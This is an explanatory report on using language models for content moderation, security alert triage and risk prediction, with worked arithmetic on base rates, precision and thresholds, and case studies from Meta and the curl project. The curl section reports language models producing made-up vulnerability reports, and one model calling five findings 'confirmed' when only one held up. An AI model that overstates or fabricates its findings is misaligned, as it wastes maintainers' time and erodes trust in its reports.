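# Risks of using language models in content moderation, cybersecurity and predictive systems

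## How language models are placed in moderation, security and prediction systems

Content moderation, cybersecurity and risk prediction all involve sorting very large numbers of cases, most of them harmless, to find the few that call for action. Social networks look for posts that break their rules, security teams look for alerts that point to a real attack, and hospitals and prison services look for the people most likely to fall seriously ill or turn violent. For years, organisations automated part of this work with classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to sort items into fixed categories, and with simpler statistical scores. Since about 2023, they have been adding language models, which are general models trained on text, and often images, that people can instruct in ordinary words.

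The two basic errors these systems make are flagging harmless items and passing harmful ones. These errors come from vague rules, missing context, unreliable scores, text written to fool the model, and staff who trust its output too readily. The harm an error does depends heavily on where the model is placed in the system and what happens after it produces an output.

### From input to appeal

Engineers call the sequence of steps from input to final decision a pipeline. For example, a user might write "I'll kill you if you're late again" under a friend's photograph. The platform's designers choose whether the model receives only the sentence or also the photograph, the earlier comments and any reports from other users. The model checks this input against a rule on threats and produces a label ("breaks the rule"), a score such as 0.83, or both. The system then compares the score with one or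 more thresholds, the scores above which it takes a given action. It may remove the post, reduce its reach, place it in a queue or do nothing. A platform can, for instance, remove posts with very high scores at once and send those with middling scores to a person. A human reviewer may look at the case, and if the post is removed, its author can appeal and get a second decision. If the system leaves a real threat up, the post is checked again only if somebody reports it.

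According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, the company compares a new moderation system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It lets the system make real decisions only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods, and then tracks its accuracy. People write the rules and make the final decision when a user appeals a disabled account.

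A login alert follows a similar route through a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) divides a SOC's work into collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real threats. Suppose an employee who always signs in from Leeds signs in from Lisbon at three in the morning. Detection software raises an alert, and a language model may then triage it by judging whether it is real and how urgent it is. In newer designs, the model also searches the company's logs before it answers, so its evidence depends partly on which searches it ran.

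In cybersecurity, the system usually either closes an alert or escalates it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) explains that a closed alert may never be reviewed, so a wrong dismissal lets an attack continue, while a wrong escalation takes up analysts' time. There is almost no appeal stage. An employee whom the system locks out will call the help desk, but an intruder has no reason to report that an alert was wrongly closed.

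In the third example, from an emergency department, a language model sits between an older predictor and a clinician. The predictor, COMPOSER, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, four to six hours before clinical signs appear. According to the conference abstract *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), COMPOSER's developers later added the language model, which processes clinicians' written notes only when the first prediction leaves the diagnosis uncertain. A clinician who gets the alert can answer "no infection suspected".

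Prisons in England and Wales use a similar arrangement without a language model. *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, a public record from the prison and probation service (HMPPS), describes a tool that estimates how many violent incidents each prisoner is at risk of. Staff combine the estimate with other information to set priorities. People have little means of appeal here too. In Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, people scored by OASys, the service's much older assessment of reoffending risk, complain that they could not challenge falsehoods in their records.

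### What a language model changes

To build a classifier for threats, a platform gathers a large set of posts, pays people to label them, and trains a model to reproduce the labels. The model learns the rule only through these examples, so if the rule changes, the platform needs new labels and has to train the model again. With a language model, the platform can instead include the written rule in the prompt, and the model can apply it to posts straight away. This practice is known as policy-as-prompt.

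Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* (2024) describes a March 2024 talk by Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early rules and later worked on policy at OpenAI. He argued that retraining moderators on a new policy can take months and realigning classifiers is also arduous, while a properly instructed language model can apply new rules rapidly. That speed is valuable in the days after a disputed election.

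A single language model can check a post for threats, translate it and summarise the case for a reviewer, whereas a threat classifier only finds threats. The model can also give reasons for its decision, which help a reviewer or an outside auditor, but those reasons are generated text and may not describe what produced the decision.

The threshold for a decision is harder to see when a language model replaces a classifier. A classifier normally outputs a number, and an engineer can move the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9. A language model may answer only "breaks the rule" or "does not", so the threshold is implicit in the wording of the instructions. Changing "threats" to "credible threats" moves it, but nobody can know by how much without testing.

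A platform that changes its model supplier can get different moderation decisions even if its rules stay the same. Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and in 2026 told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a forum administrator complains that Gemini Flash 2.0 is not good enough for the community and is told that the model is several versions out of date. Hosted classifiers can also change without their users choosing it, but an update to a language model may affect every task an organisation uses it for.

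The two kinds of system overlap in practice. Meta trained its moderation models partly on past decisions by human reviewers, so they learned from examples, as a classifier does. According to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), Meta employees told the Guardian that moderation also combines large language models with older filtering and ranking algorithms. A wrongly removed Instagram post is therefore not evidence about language models until someone establishes which component removed it.

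### Advising, ranking and acting alone

If a model mistakes the comment about being late for a threat, the consequences depend on the model's role. If the model only advises, a moderator sees the warning, recognises a joke and moves on, losing a few seconds. If the model ranks comments for review, the joke goes near the top of the queue and pushes another case down, and on a busy day nobody may reach that case. If the model acts alone, the comment disappears, and the person who wrote it has to notice, appeal and wait.

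Threats that a model misses are harder for people to catch when the model controls more of what they see. An analyst who reads every login alert alongside the model's opinion can still spot an intruder the model dismissed. An analyst who works down a list ranked by the model will reach that alert late, and one who sees only the alerts the model escalates will never see it.

A system's category depends on how people use its output, not on what the vendor calls the product. The sepsis alert is advisory because a clinician responds to it, while the prison violence estimate is used for ranking. A triage model that closes some alerts and escalates the rest may look like an assistant, but it acts alone on the alerts it closes. A ranking system also acts alone on anything it places below the point where staff stop reading. Meta divides the work partly by how much harm an error could cause. It keeps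 people on appeals over disabled accounts and on reports to the police, where a mistake can do the most damage to one person.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a platform runs 1,000 posts through a model and experts then establish which ones really broke the rules. The counts here are invented.

| | Breaks the rules | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Passed | 20 | 860 | 880 |
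| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 40 harmless posts that the system flagged are false positives. The 20 harmful posts that it passed are false negatives, or misses. The base rate is the share of all posts that are harmful, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the system flagged, here 80 out of 100, or 80%.

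Raising the threshold so that the system flags only 70 posts, 60 of them harmful, increases precision to 86% and lowers recall to 60% without changing the model. Reporting only one of these figures hides the trade-off. The base rate is the baseline for judging precision, since flagging posts at random would be right 10% of the time. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, a British government study of conventional machine learning, uses the same baseline for its models, so a model with no skill gets a score equal to the share of people who go on to commit serious violence.

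Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM* (2025) gives both for the sepsis system, tested on past patients. The original predictor had a recall of 76.7% and a precision of 27.2%, so nearly three in four alerts were false. Adding a language model to work through the possible diagnoses raised precision to 57.3% and lowered recall to 72.8%. False alarms became much less common, but the system missed about four more cases in every hundred patients with sepsis. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed case does and on whether clinicians had begun to ignore the old alerts.

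Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the precision of the company's removals, meaning the share that were correct, above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, or about one wrong removal in ten. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. These figures combine removals of every kind, so they don't show how the language models perform by themselves, and they don't measure recall.

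### How far deployment has gone

Of the three fields, moderation has moved fastest, and Meta is the best-documented case. In May 2025 the company wrote that language models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas" (reported by the public radio station WYSU, 2025). On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years", wherever they consistently beat its current methods. It would also rely less on the outside vendors that supply human moderators. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models. Meta named scams, illicit drug sales and repetitive reviews of graphic content as suitable work, and said the systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages previously.

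The change then happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. By June, language models had taken over about half of the cases that would otherwise have gone to human reviewers that year, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times. They also said Meta planned to cut human review by more than 90% for some types of content. 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) gives the fullest summary. The figure does not mean half of all moderation decisions, because Meta's automated systems already handled some of them. Meta says its tests show that the models make fewer mistakes than human reviewers, while some employees say the rollout has moved faster than the checks on it.

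Meta credits its use of language models "to close enforcement gaps" for a fall in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. However, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had said in March that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, so the method of measurement may also have changed over this period. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urge the company to publish its test results.

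Smaller sites are losing Perspective API, a widely used Google classifier that flags toxic comments. The service closes on 31 December 2026. Google released it in 2017, and by 2021 the company's Jigsaw unit was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites "less demand for a standalone tool" and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. In the Discourse thread, users who ask what to do next are told to use general AI models.

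Security teams widely use AI, but often outside a defined workflow. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow, leaving 43% who use them without one. The survey counts older machine learning together with language models, so at most 79% of respondents use language models.

Much of the day-to-day use of language models in security is modest. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a field study in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, now an old model, over ten months, or about seven per analyst a month. The analysts most often used it to find out what a command does (31%), followed by writing and editing text (22%).

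Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* and collected 15 uses for language models. Most interviewees valued the models for reports and summaries of threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so the early ones concern much weaker models than the late ones. Automated response is the most autonomous use, in which software disables an account or isolates a machine without human involvement. Hubbard counts response among the stages that AI is already changing, but most of these practitioners would not use a language model for the analysis that has to come before it.

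Language models have advanced least in prediction. The sepsis system was deployed in two emergency departments from August 2024 and had produced 1,978 alerts by March 2025. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of them, down from 25–30% before the language model was added. These percentages measure how often clinicians accepted the alerts, and clinicians can accept an alert that is wrong.

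In criminal justice, most of what the public hears called AI prediction involves no language model. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, classify OASys as an actuarial tool built on weighted statistical scores, although Statewatch calls it AI. They find that the probation service of England and Wales still makes limited use of AI, and that AI-enabled risk assessment has only been proposed. The service does have a language-model search of case notes and a transcription tool, Justice Transcribe, which summarised more than 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026. Neither tool scores anyone, but a probation officer who later assesses someone's risk may be working from one of those summaries, and an omission or invention in it can affect the assessment.

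## False positives, false negatives and base rates

When harmful items are rare, a model can judge nearly every item correctly and still be wrong in most of its flags. A small error rate on a huge number of harmless items produces more false alarms than there are harmful items to find. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies to language models, older classifiers and human reviewers.

### Why most flags can be wrong

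Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 0.5% break its rules. Its model catches 95% of the posts that break the rules (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). These invented figures give the following counts.

| | Breaks the rules | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,750 | 9,950 | 14,700 |
| Passed | 250 | 985,050 | 985,300 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

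Only 4,750 of the 14,700 flagged posts are harmful, a precision of 32%. Overall accuracy is nearly useless when harm is rare, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.5% of these posts correctly, compared with 99% for the model.

The general formula follows from the table. Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. Harmful flagged posts make up b × r of the total, and harmless flagged posts make up (1 − b) × f, so:

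precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The same result is easier to see in odds. Before the model classifies a post, the odds that it breaks the rules are 1 to 199. A flag multiplies those odds by r/f, here 95, which gives 95 to 199, or a probability of 32%. The flag is strong evidence, but the starting odds are so low that a flagged post is still more likely to be harmless than not.

To reach 90% precision, the platform would need to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.05%, or roughly one wrong flag per 1,900 harmless posts instead of one per 100. Even finding every harmful post would raise precision only to 33% if the false-positive rate stayed at 1%.

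People often confuse the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that the system flags (1% here), with the share of flagged posts that are harmless (68%). A vendor can therefore accurately advertise a 1% false-positive rate even when moderators find that most of the system's flags are wrong.

The same model also has a different precision wherever the base rate differs:

| Base rate | Precision at 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate |
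|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.5% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

Test results can therefore overstate a model's precision, because developers often test on collections with a much higher share of harmful items than real traffic. The 1,000-post example in the previous section had a base rate of 10% and a precision of 67%. With the same recall and false-positive rate but a base rate of 0.5%, precision would be about 8%. Posts that users have reported are more likely to break the rules than posts in general, so a model that is too imprecise to use on all posts may be quite precise on reported ones.

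Base rates well below 1% are realistic for many kinds of content. Meta puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content in the second quarter of 2026 at 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. These figures give a rough idea of the rate among new posts, which is probably higher because moderation had already removed some content.

### The same problem in intrusion detection

Security researchers have long known about this problem. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) examines it in software that searches a computer network's activity logs for break-ins. The fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance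 of being ill.

Axelsson then imagines a small site with a few dozen users, which produces 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack. Even if the detector catches every attack, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of attacks at that false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real, so a large drop in recall reduces precision only slightly. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and precision falls to around 2%. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system far more than the detection rate does.

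Axelsson presents the figures for the site as assumptions. He also thought that a security officer who found half the alarms false would soon learn to ignore them all, even with time to check each one. This claim has weaker support than the arithmetic, because nobody had yet run experiments on it in intrusion detection and he had to rely on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He also mentions old advice among burglars to test an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

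Language models usually triage alerts that other software has already raised, so the base rate they face is the precision of that software. Axelsson's bad day has 100 false alarms and two real ones. If a language model correctly dismisses 95 of the false alarms and keeps both real ones, the analyst sees seven alerts, and precision rises from 2% to 29%. The sepsis system described earlier improved in a similar way, by adding a second check to an existing predictor. But the model cannot recover an attack that the software missed, and it adds misses of its own. A detector that catches 70% of attacks, followed by a model that keeps 90% of the real alerts, catches 63% overall.

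Misses are also much harder to count than false alarms. In the million-post example, 99.97% of the posts that the model passed were harmless, but the figure would be 99.5% even for a model that passed every post. Axelsson similarly finds that when intrusions are this rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, however poor the detector. Estimating the number of misses requires checking a sample of the passed items. With 250 harmful posts among 985,300, a reviewer would read nearly 4,000 posts for each miss found. Checking a sample of flagged posts takes far less work, which may be one reason why companies publish precision more readily than recall.

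### Where to set the threshold

An organisation can trade misses against false alarms by moving the threshold, and the right place for it depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the system acts, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

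act when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right probability threshold for flagging a case depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad, it is 20/21, or about 95%. The usual default of 50% is right only when the two errors are equally bad.

At a threshold of 5%, an item that only just qualifies is harmless about 19 times in 20, and the system should still flag it. Low precision is therefore not a fault in itself. Whether the model with 32% precision is better than no model depends on how serious each kind of error is. If a miss is weighted at 20 points and a false alarm at one, the model's errors on the million posts add up to 14,950 points, compared with 100,000 for flagging nothing. If the weights are reversed, its errors add up to 199,250 points, compared with 5,000 for flagging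 nothing.

This explains why security staff often say they prefer false alarms to misses. A false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes, while a missed intruder may steal the company's customer database. It also suggests that one system should have several thresholds. Sending a harmless post to a human reviewer does little damage, so a 5% probability that a post is harmful may be enough to send it for review. Deleting the post or closing the author's account should require a much higher probability.

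It is harder to decide whose harm to count when setting the threshold. Suppose that leaving a scam account open does 20 units of harm. A wrong ban does one unit of harm to the platform, which must handle the complaints, and 399 units to the account's owner, who loses trade from a shop run through it. A platform that counts only its own harm from a wrong ban will ban accounts that have more than about a 5% chance of being scams. If it counts the shopkeeper's harm too, the threshold rises to 400/420, or about 95%. Security teams have less of this problem, because the organisation that receives the false alarms is mostly the one that would suffer the breach.

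Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the rule to security alerts. They count a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1%, and compare it with thresholds of 50% and 70% on a public dataset of network traffic. The low threshold reduced the weighted total of errors by orders of magnitude. However, the experiment used two conventional classifiers, not language models, and simulated the analysts' decisions with fixed rules. The low threshold's advantage is also partly built in, because the scoring used the same ten-to-one weighting that produced the threshold. The experiment still illustrates how much harm a poorly chosen threshold can do. An analyst who waits for 70% confidence before escalating an alert treats a false alarm as more than twice as bad as a missed attack.

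The rule has two practical weaknesses. First, it works only if p is a real probability, but a model's score of 0.05 may not correspond to a 5% chance, and a language model that answers only yes or no provides no p. Second, the rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which stops being true when staff run out of time. If a team can investigate 100 alerts a day, the fortieth false alarm takes up a few minutes, but the hundred-and-first may keep the team from investigating a real attack. A threshold that looked sensible for each alert separately is then too low for the team as a whole.

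### Meta's precision figures

The most prominent precision figures in content moderation are Meta's, quoted earlier: over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and around 91% and 92% respectively by mid-2026. If both Instagram figures are accurate, the share of removals there that were wrong fell substantially, from as much as 13% to about 8%.

To get these numbers, Meta's reviewers relabel a sample of the content the company acted on. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. The company reports the result as a range with 95% confidence. The reviewers apply Meta's own policies, so precision measures how faithfully the company enforces its rules, and a post removed under a bad rule counts as a correct removal. Meta says the measure covers "the majority" of its enforcement actions but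 does not say which ones it leaves out.

Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This is consistent with one removal in ten being wrong, because Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted. But the 0.1% figure is a very poor measure of how accurate the removals were. In the million-post example, the model wrongly flagged just under 1% of all posts, yet two-thirds of its flags were wrong.

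The absolute numbers give a better sense of how many people are affected. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that removing more content at the same precision produces more mistakes. A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025, while describing its rate of mistakes as otherwise consistent.

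A platform's average precision, the share of its removals that are correct, mostly reflects how it handles spam. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Suppose that it removes 300 million pieces of spam, 92% of them correctly, and 8 million violent posts, 60% of them correctly. The combined precision is 91%. If precision on the violent posts rose to 95%, the combined figure would still be only 92%. Facebook could therefore wrongly remove a lot of political speech that resembles incitement without visibly changing the average. Meta measures each type of harm separately when it counts false positives, but the highlights of its reports give only the averages for each platform.

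The largest gap concerns missed violations. A platform can raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations and leaving the rest up. The digital-rights group SMEX argues that something like this happened in early 2025, when Meta announced that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta had just cut back its proactive searches for less serious violations, and wrongful removals will fall when a company removes fewer posts overall. The trade publication Social Media Today makes the same argument about bullying and harassment, where Meta was taking much less action and finding less of the material before users reported it.

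Meta responds that prevalence, its estimate of how much violating material people still see, stayed about the same in most areas. A large increase in misses should eventually raise prevalence, but prevalence is a weak substitute for recall because it also depends on how much harmful material people post, how widely it spreads and how reviewers label the samples. In the third quarter of 2025, the prevalence of nudity and violent content rose on both platforms, and the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose on Facebook. Meta attributed the increases largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow. That may well be right, but if such changes can raise measured prevalence, small movements in it cannot show whether misses have increased.

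Meta says that in one test its language models beat both its existing automation and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities, but it gave no error rates with the claim.

### Vulnerability reports at curl

The software project curl provides a rare public record of how precision changed over time and how the changes affected the people who check the flags. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Outsiders who think they have found a security flaw in it send a report to a team of about seven people, who decide whether the flaw is real. Each report is in effect a flag, and precision is the share of reports that the team confirms. The reports come from many people using many tools, so the figures describe all the reports together, not the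 output of any one language model.

In April 2019 the curl project began paying bounties for reports of real vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder and lead developer, counted 477 reports over the next five and a half years. The team confirmed about 15% of them as vulnerabilities, and another 19% were ordinary bugs. The remaining 65% were neither. The team could tolerate this because most of the bad reports were obviously bad and could be dismissed in a few minutes.

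According to Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, the share of reports that turned out to be real fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. By the middle of that year, about a fifth of all submissions were what he calls "AI slop", reports that a language model had plainly made up. These were long and looked competent, so they took far more effort to disprove than earlier bad reports. Stenberg's weekly email of 20 December 2025 records twelve submissions through the reporting platform HackerOne in seven days, none of which identified a real flaw. A week later, he reports nine submissions and one confirmed flaw, along with a report that ran to 736 lines.

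Language models were not the only cause. Stenberg writes in *A curl 2025 review* that reports without obvious signs of AI had also become much worse, though when he announced the end of the bounty, he presumed that AI had misled those reporters too. HackerOne's data showed no similar surge at Ruby, Node and Rails, other open-source projects that paid bounties. Stenberg thought the money was a large part of the explanation, but he did not know why curl attracted more bad reports than other projects. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards.

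The curl project moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, where the number of reports dropped sharply, then moved back on 1 March because GitHub's tools did not suit the team. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that made-up reports had almost disappeared and that the share of reports that were confirmed was back at 15–16%. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and almost all of them showed signs of AI use.

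Stenberg credits the tooling for this improvement, rather than the end of the bounty. Asked on social media what the project had done to improve the reports, he answered as bagder: "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Removing the money probably did discourage some worthless reports, and the two changes came too close together to separate their effects neatly. But ending the bounty cannot explain why more people found real flaws. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. His poll was informal, but it suggests that better models were the main cause of the recovery.

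### When a model calls its own findings confirmed

In two audits in 2026, Anthropic's models searched curl's code directly, so their claims can be compared with the curl team's verdicts. The first audit used Mythos, a model that Anthropic had initially withheld from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. In May, somebody with access to Mythos ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the project the results, which listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that, after several hours of checking, the curl team agreed with one, which it rated as low severity. Three were false positives, in which the model had flagged behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

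"Confirmed" meant that the model had rechecked each candidate against the source code. Rechecking can catch a misread line, but it is less likely to catch a mistaken definition of a vulnerability, because the same model applies the same definition both times.

One real finding out of five is a precision of 20%, but five cases are too few to judge the model by. The base rate also matters, because an equally good tool will have lower precision on code with fewer flaws. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so many of the easier flaws were already gone when Mythos searched the code. Mythos also listed about twenty bugs that it did not label as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those.

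The second audit was larger. On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source software for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last of these had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Overall, though, 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something that needed fixing. The scanner's precision was 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for defects of any kind. Its weakness was judging how serious a defect was, which Stenberg says human reporters also do badly.

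Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability is a matter of judgement, and the standard can change. In April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then decided it was just a bug. By November the team had deliberately raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. The confirmed rate of 11% under the stricter standard is therefore not directly comparable with the 15% under the old one.

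### Better precision, more work

The recovery in precision did not make the curl team's job easier, because the volume of reports doubled. Suppose curl received 100 reports over some period in 2025. At a confirmed rate of 5%, five were real vulnerabilities and 95 were not. In a period of the same length in spring 2026, it would have received 200 reports, and at a rate of 15%, 30 would have been real and 170 would not. The number of real vulnerabilities rose sixfold, but the number of reports that were not vulnerabilities also rose, by almost 80%.

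The lower the precision, the more checking the team does for each real vulnerability. In mid-2025 Stenberg estimated that every report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours, or roughly 1.5 to 12 hours of work. At a 5% confirmed rate, the team would spend 30 to 240 hours on reports for each real vulnerability, compared with 10 to 80 hours at 15%. The work per vulnerability therefore fell by two-thirds, but the number of real vulnerabilities rose sixfold, so the total work still increased.

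A real vulnerability also takes more work than a false one once the team has told them apart. Somebody has to write a fix, work out which versions are affected, agree on the severity with the person who reported it and publish a detailed advisory. Many other reports also create work. In 2026, before the November scan, about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs, which the team would want to fix anyway.

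By late May, reports were arriving more than once a day, at four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg, who already worked about 50 hours a week, was spending almost all his days on them, and described the pressure on the team as unlike anything in the project's nearly thirty years. curl published nine vulnerabilities in all of 2025. In April 2026 he guessed that the year's total might approach 50, and by November the team had confirmed 81.

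The threshold rule helps explain why the team kept reading reports even when fewer than one in twenty was real. Because curl is installed on billions of devices, a missed flaw could easily do more than 20 times as much harm as a wasted afternoon. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported the worst flaw in curl for years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg says the team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the team had ignored AI-generated reports, the flaw would have remained until someone else found it.

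The team could not safely ignore the reports, so it tried to control how and when they arrived. It refused all vulnerability reports in July, which Stenberg called possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited. Since 26 October it has asked people to submit less serious reports in public, so that others can help assess them. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a minor flaw before users receive the fix, but the team accepted that risk because it could no longer keep up with the reports in private.

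## Ambiguous rules and uneven errors in content moderation

The calculations so far assumed that each post is either harmful or harmless and that the correct label is known. This is nearly true for spam, but two careful people can apply the same rule to the same insult, joke or angry political post and disagree. A platform therefore has to decide whose answer is correct before it can count errors.

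### Three kinds of moderation error

People use "moderation error" for three failures that need different remedies. Suppose a platform bans threats of violence but lets users quote a threat to report it.

A misreading is an error about what a post means. For example, a model may take "I'll kill you if you're late again" for a real threat because it does not recognise the joke, or because it was not given the photograph above the comment. A more capable model or more context usually helps.

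A misapplication occurs when a model interprets a post correctly but applies the rule incorrectly. For example, a woman posts a screenshot of a threat that a stranger sent her, with the caption "This is what I woke up to". The rule plainly allows this, but the model removes the screenshot because its training has made it too likely to remove violent language. More context won't fix this error, so the platform has to test for the tendency and correct it through training or instructions.

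Gap-filling happens when a rule does not settle a case and the model has to decide anyway. For example, a football fan might write that the manager "deserves a slap". The rule does not specify whether this counts as a threat, and whoever wrote the rule may never have considered the question. If the model removes a post that the rule's writer would have left up, it has not misread the post or the rule, and only somebody with authority over the rule can decide whether such posts are allowed.

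Meta's precision figures combine errors caused by gaps in the rules, misread posts and misapplied rules. A platform can separate these by asking several of the people who wrote a rule to judge a disputed post independently. If they disagree, the rule has a gap. If they agree with each other but not with the model, the model has misread the post or misapplied the rule, and asking it to paraphrase the post gives a clue about which.

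### How policy-as-prompt works

On a platform that uses policy-as-prompt, staff condense the full written policy into a prompt. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. For each new post, the platform's software sends the model the prompt and the post, asks for an answer in a fixed form, such as "remove" or "allow", and acts on that answer. To change a rule, staff edit the prompt.

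Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe a "prompt stack", in which the instructions of the company that built a language model outrank those of the businesses that use it. A platform may therefore not realize that instructions it does not control can override its moderation rules. They also point out that human moderators and outside experts used to test and argue over draft guidelines, while a prompt has to convey all of that nuance by itself.

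Better models will misread fewer posts and will probably follow clear rules more faithfully. Errors that come from filling gaps in the rules will be harder to reduce, because the missing information is not in the text. Suppose two platforms both ban "degrading language about women", but only one means to include rap lyrics. A model given only those words has to treat both platforms alike, so it will be wrong for one of them however capable it is. Better models should reduce the problem, because they can guess what most rule-writers would want or report that a rule is unclear. But they cannot know what a particular platform decided unless somebody has written the decision down, and new slang and events keep producing cases that nobody has decided.

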